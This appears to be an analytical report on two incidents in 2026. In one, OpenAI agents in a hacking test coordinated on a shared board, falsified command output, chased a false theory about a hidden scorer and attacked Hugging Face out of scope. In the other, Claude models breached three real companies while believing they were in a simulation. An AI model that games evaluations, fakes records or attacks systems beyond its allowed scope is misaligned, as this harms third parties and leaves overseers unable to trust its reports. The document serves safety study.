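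The group also learned from failures. One agent volunteered to force a reset of its machine and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded the loss was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the experiment. Later that day, an agent called off another kind of test when several volunteers fell silent. Seven agents had stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours, although Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that the test was the cause. Each of these crashes removed only the agent that took the risk, but getting caught could have stopped them all.

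### False claims on the board

How long a false claim survived depended largely on whether events could contradict it.

| Claim | How the agents could test it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The exposed credentials work | Log in | Confirmed |
| The calculated flag is correct | Compare it with a real flag | Confirmed |
| Memory shortages cause machines to reset | Collect reports of resets | Abandoned after counterexamples |
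| Resets come at regular intervals | Wait for the next one | Forecasts failed, but some agents had already acted on one |
| A modified target will load after a reset | Cause a reset | Never seen to work |
| The scorer reads transcripts | Submit a flag and learn the score | Shaped the group's work for days, though false |

The trip-wires produced many small false alarms. Agents set them off by touching their own flag files, and then apologised to the board. The agent responsible could usually see what it had done, so these mistakes were easy to correct.

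An agent's machine would occasionally return to an earlier state. These resets interested the agents because one might load a modified target. One agent announced, on very little evidence, that resets came at regular intervals and predicted the next one. When it didn't happen, other agents quickly rejected the theory. A later forecast, based on the gap between two waves of resets, did more damage because the agent that made it persuaded others to speed up their plans. The predicted wave didn't come either. Eventually an agent set up an automatic log of reset times, which could help distinguish between explanations.

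The plan to load modified targets lasted even longer. Wijk and colleagues ranked posts by how strongly other agents reacted to them, and the post with the first code for this plan ranked highest, though no agent had seen the plan work. They think the plan may have been completely unfounded, because the test might never have fetched its targets from the place where the agents put their versions. OpenAI confirms that the agents replaced a stored copy of a target and says a newly started target could have used it, but it found no evidence that any did.

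Some agents also believed that Hugging Face might host the targets or part of the scorer. One of the main coordinators thought this unlikely but assigned agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest, although this is uncertain because its run ended soon afterwards.

The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face had good evidence that they could get in, but little evidence that anything inside would help them. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were looking for the scorer's code, information about it or direct access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels in detail. They add that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting.

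### Whether copies can replace a human selector

A copy provides new evidence if it repeats an experiment, but may provide none if it only agrees. The value of agreement, like that of any check, depends on t/f, which here is how often copies agree with a true claim divided by how often they agree with a false one. For a break-in, this ratio is very high, because copies that tried a falsely claimed method would see it fail. For the belief about the scorer, it was probably close to 1, because the agents had taken the belief from the same paper and would have held it whether or not OpenAI had set up the check. As with Kohli's judges, adding more copies with the same error would have helped little.

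There are signs that these agents thought alike. At least three seem to have found ways to falsify the output of a command before anyone publicised one. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board. Agents also understood messages that seemed to contain too little context to make sense. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the writers and readers were copies of the same or similar models. Similar agents can work together more easily, but they have more trouble catching a mistake they share.

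The methods that spread weren't necessarily the best ones. The early ways of falsifying output attracted little notice, while a later one that came with code and instructions spread quickly. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the code and instructions may explain the difference, but they aren't sure. If they are right, a method's spread depended on how easy it was to copy as well as how effective it was.

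The agents used the board to approve actions as well as to check results, with mixed success. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as permission. Another asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature can prove who made a claim but not that the claim is true, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

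So copies could replace a human selector when the agent making an attempt could see its result. For the hidden scorer, they provided more experiments and volunteers but no independent view. Whether they would have corrected the mistake with more time is unclear. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and the investigators don't know why. Wijk and colleagues also find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

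### Real companies mistaken for simulations

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, the tests were meant to run in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs in three incidents, or about one run in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

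The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, each working on a different exercise. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation.

This is a different mistake from misjudging whether an attempt worked. The models could be right that an attack had worked but wrong about what they had attacked, because a server that lets an intruder in responds in much the same way whether it belongs to a real company or to a test. Repeating the attack wouldn't have exposed the error, since the server would have responded the same way again. The models needed evidence about the target. Paganini reports that even when there were signs that the target was real, each model behaved differently from the others.

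A misaligned agent that mistakes a real company for a simulation may do damage it would otherwise have avoided. But if the agent wants to look harmless in tests, the same mistake might lead it to hold back from a real target.

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident don't seem to have mistaken a real company for a fictional one. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often recognised the attack as out of scope, and one noted that its instructions covered only the target server. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an agent will attack a real company only if it thinks the company is fictional.

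The people in charge were also slow to notice. The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's evaluations with Irregular dates from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified all three by the next day. The evidence had been in the records for about three months before anyone noticed it.

### How far the evidence reaches

People had given these agents hacking tasks, and the agents in the OpenAI case were pursuing a high score on the test. OpenAI intended neither the cheating nor the attack, so the case fits the definition of autonomous misalignment, but it involved no long-term goal of the agents' own. An agent with such a goal would have to verify something other than a score. It could see whether it had copied files, but if it wanted people to keep trusting it, it would face a hidden judge much like the one these agents imagined.

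OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, or the system prompts and automatic reviews it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems in ExploitGym to less than 1% of its earlier level. Anthropic's models also ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, though they had their normal safety training. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often deployed agents would do such things, but better evidence of what agents can and can't recognise once they try.

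The main model in the OpenAI case was also unusual because OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents. During training, it had sometimes improvised ways to communicate, and some of this behaviour had earned rewards. A less persistent model might have given up on the impossible tasks, and one with less practice working with others might never have spread its results.

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do and on falsified records. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This matters because an agent could test a stolen solution on its own target but couldn't test a theory about the scorer that way. Wijk and colleagues also found falsified command output in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts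 it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These two statements may refer to different records, but neither report settles this.

Wijk and colleagues also relied on agents to select evidence, because the transcripts were too long to read. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They searched the transcripts and wrote well over 1,000 pages of summaries, with errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest. They warn that the agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was, and can't rule out that the agents misled them deliberately. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on July 13, and could remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say that nothing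 important to their conclusions was removed except where they note it.

The incidents that come to light are not a random sample. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and many messages, and both companies eventually noticed it. An agent that judged its attempts well, and acted only on the one that worked, would leave far fewer traces. Agents that tried something and failed quietly are also unlikely to appear in a public report. Anthropic's review comes closer to measuring a rate because it started from all 141,006 runs, but it counted break-ins, not mistaken judgements. As Lowenstein Sandler points out, two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry.
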